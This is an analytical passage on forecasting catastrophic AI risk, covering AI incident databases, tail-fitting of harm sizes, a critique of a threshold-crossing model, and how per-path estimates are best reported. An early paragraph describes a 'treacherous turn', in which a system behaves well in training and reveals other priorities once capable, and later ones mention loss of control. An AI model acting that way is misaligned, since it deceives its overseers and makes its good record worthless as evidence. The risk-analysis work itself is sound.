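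A system that can get through one stage of a path to harm is probably capable enough to get through the next, so multiplying the stages' separate probabilities would probably understate the risk. If a path had five stages with a 10% chance each, multiplying would give one in 100,000. If success at the first stage raised the chance at each later one to 50%, the result would be about 0.6%, over 600 times as high. Righetti makes the same kind of adjustment for attackers, since someone skilled enough to make a virus is also more likely to overcome practical obstacles.

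Small failures may also give no warning of large ones. Grey and Segerie describe the possibility of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and reveals other priorities once it is capable enough. A long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence about what such a system would do later.

### Databases of AI incidents

Databases of AI incidents, unlike catalogues of old wars and plagues, record harms in which AI was actually involved, but they too pool different kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database. Of the 1,498 incidents it contained in June 2026, 567 involved malicious actors, 314 were failures or limitations of AI systems, and 243 concerned discrimination or toxic content. Misinformation,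 privacy and two smaller categories made up the rest. As TIME points out, the underlying database puts self-driving cars and chatbots in the same list.

The number of AI incidents depends heavily on the definition. By November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative had classified 1,600 incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges three databases and reports 9,001 between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD's monitor listed about 16,358 in July 2026, but that figure includes hazards that have not caused harm. One entry is an open letter in which economists warn of job losses.

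It is also unclear where one incident ends. Gomez and colleagues describe how people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. They suggest a single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole episode could rate 4 or 5. Compilers of war catalogues similarly have to decide whether to count battles or whole wars.

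The mix of incidents also changes over time. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This changing mix alone could alter a tail fitted to all incidents.

There appears to be no published list of deaths by incident, so nobody can fit a tail to the death counts. The tracker grades 13 categories of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. These scales are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unknown amount. One entry from 2018 has a 4 for physical harm and lists the victims as airline passengers and crew. It apparently refers to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. On a related scale from MIT FutureTech, the top level is for more than a million deaths.

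An analyst could estimate a tail exponent from such grades only if each level had a fixed range of deaths. Suppose 100 incidents reach level 4 and one of them reaches level 5, which starts at a million deaths. Alpha is 0.67 if level 4 starts at 1,000 deaths and 0.4 if it starts at ten. The grades are also unreliable. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two experts graded ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

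AI incident databases can't measure how risk changes over time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists 149 reported incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a rise could come from more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. Trout and colleagues tried to correct for use. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of use grew 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over that period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

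NASA runs a database of voluntary reports of aviation incidents, and warns that the reports can't show how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). Self-driving cars are a partial exception among AI systems, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and the distance driven.

### What small incidents can rule out

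None of the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker killed a million people. If one stable process produced them all, we could be 95% confident that the chance of the next one doing so is below 3/1,600, or about 0.19%. At 362 incidents a year, that still allows up to 0.7 such disasters a year, so counting alone rules out very little, even on the most favourable assumption.

A forecaster can get a much lower figure by fitting a tail to the sizes of the small incidents and extending it, but this works only if the same process produces the large ones. A road crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicles, while a faulty update could disable the brakes of every self-driving car at once. Because the two have different causes and different limits, a million harmless trips provide hardly any evidence about such an update.

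The process must also be stable. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. An agent's failure a year ago may have been harmless because the agent wasn't capable of doing more damage. In that case, its record bounds the harm from agents of that ability, but not from their successors.

Small incidents are most informative when large ones begin as small ones, as epidemics do. If 1,000 agents of the same kind escaped a first layer of security and none got through the second, that kind of agent would have less than about a 0.3% chance of getting through that second layer. Such a record is narrower than an incident database but much more useful, because it covers one stage of one path to a large incident.

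### Modelled tails and observed tails

Some researchers do argue that the tail of AI harms is heavy or becoming heavier. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, derives a heavy tail from a mathematical model, without any data on losses. A quantity s, such as computing power or the intensity of an attack, varies at random. Below a threshold c there is no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a new state and the loss is

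loss = k (s − c)^q

where k and q are constants. A loss above x then requires s to exceed

c + (x/k)^(1/q)

Whether the losses have a heavy tail therefore depends on the distribution of s. In Perrier's working example, q is 1/2 if the loss is proportional to how far the system moves. A loss ten times as large then requires s to go 100 times as far past the threshold. If s has an exponential tail, the tail of the losses falls even faster than an exponential. If s follows a power law with exponent a, the losses follow one with exponent 2a, so their tail is lighter than that of s. A heavy tail in the losses has to come from the assumptions, as Powers and Xu found for mixtures.

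The paper's main theorem also conflicts with its later formulas. The theorem assumes that as a loss x grows, the distance past the threshold needed to produce it shrinks to zero, so the chance of crossing the threshold nearly equals the chance of an enormous loss. In the formula above, that distance grows with x.

The distance would shrink if the loss were k (s − c)^(−q), which grows without limit as s falls toward the threshold c. The losses would then follow a power law with an alpha of 1/q, provided s has some chance of landing just above c. But a system barely past the threshold would do more harm than one far past it, which is hard to justify. The model is useful for thinking about sudden failures, but it is not evidence that AI losses have a heavy tail.

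Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in actual cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Several families have since brought wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that some could settle for millions or tens of millions.

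The largest loss tends to rise as incidents become more numerous, whether the tail is thin or heavy. If losses were exponential, going from 100 incidents to 400 would raise the expected largest loss by about 27%. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is far larger, so more incidents alone would not explain it if losses were exponential. But the cases involve different uses of AI, including customer service, search results and emotional dependence on chatbots. If people put AI to new uses with larger typical losses, the record loss will rise even if every use has a thin tail.

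A few prominent cases aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the report doesn't fit a distribution to them. Its conclusion is more cautious than the heading. It warns that losses *could* become heavy-tailed if insurers and companies make little effort to control extreme risks. Observing a tail would require many losses of one kind, measured in the same way. The shared database of incidents and claims that Trout and colleagues recommend might eventually provide such data for routine losses. They expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for events that cost more than about $50 billion, such as bioterrorism or loss of control.

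### What to report

A forecaster should give a separate estimate for each path, so that people can check it against the evidence for that path. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies that AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. If alpha is between 0.34 and 0.62, between 0.4% and 4.7% of such epidemics would kill at least 10% of humanity. Over 25 years, AI-assisted epidemics would then add between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that large.

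Steinhardt added ten points for AI as a whole. Someone who accepts the epidemic estimate but wants to reach ten must attribute at least 8.6 points to the other paths, mostly without historical death tolls to go on. The epidemic estimate is also rough, but it is clear which assumptions to question: that the 2028 forecast holds for 25 years and that the power law continues up to 800 million deaths.

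The report should set aside some probability for paths to harm that nobody has described, which fitted curves can't supply. The Good–Turing method, a standard one for unseen categories, estimates the chance that the next event is of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events. Every kind of catastrophe on Steinhardt's strict list of 17 occurs more than once, so the estimate is zero. If a finer classification made three of the 17 the only ones of their kind, the estimate would be 18%. The method is more useful as a check on overconfidence than as a source of precise numbers, and it assumes that new kinds will keep appearing at the old rate, which AI may well change.

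The pooled figure is still worth giving as a comparison. Steinhardt's is 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity. If the estimates for the separate AI paths add up to 5% a year, the forecaster expects AI to make such catastrophes about 26 times as common as they have been, and should be able to explain why. The comparison helps identify extreme estimates, though an extreme estimate may still be correct.

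The total also depends on how the forecaster classifies events. An AI system beyond human control might kill people by releasing a pathogen. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to epidemics and 1% to loss of control, and half of the loss-of-control catastrophes would involve a pathogen. The total is 3% if the epidemic estimate excludes those cases and 2.5% if it already includes them. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes, which would make such overlaps common.

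A larger problem is that once nearly everyone uses AI, almost any attacker will have used it for something, so a count of "AI-enabled" epidemics will include many that would have happened anyway. It is better to estimate the risk with and without AI's contribution and report the difference. In the survey, the label could cover the whole annual risk of 1.5%, although AI adds 1.2 points of it. With safeguards, the label could cover the whole 0.4%, although AI would add only 0.1 points.
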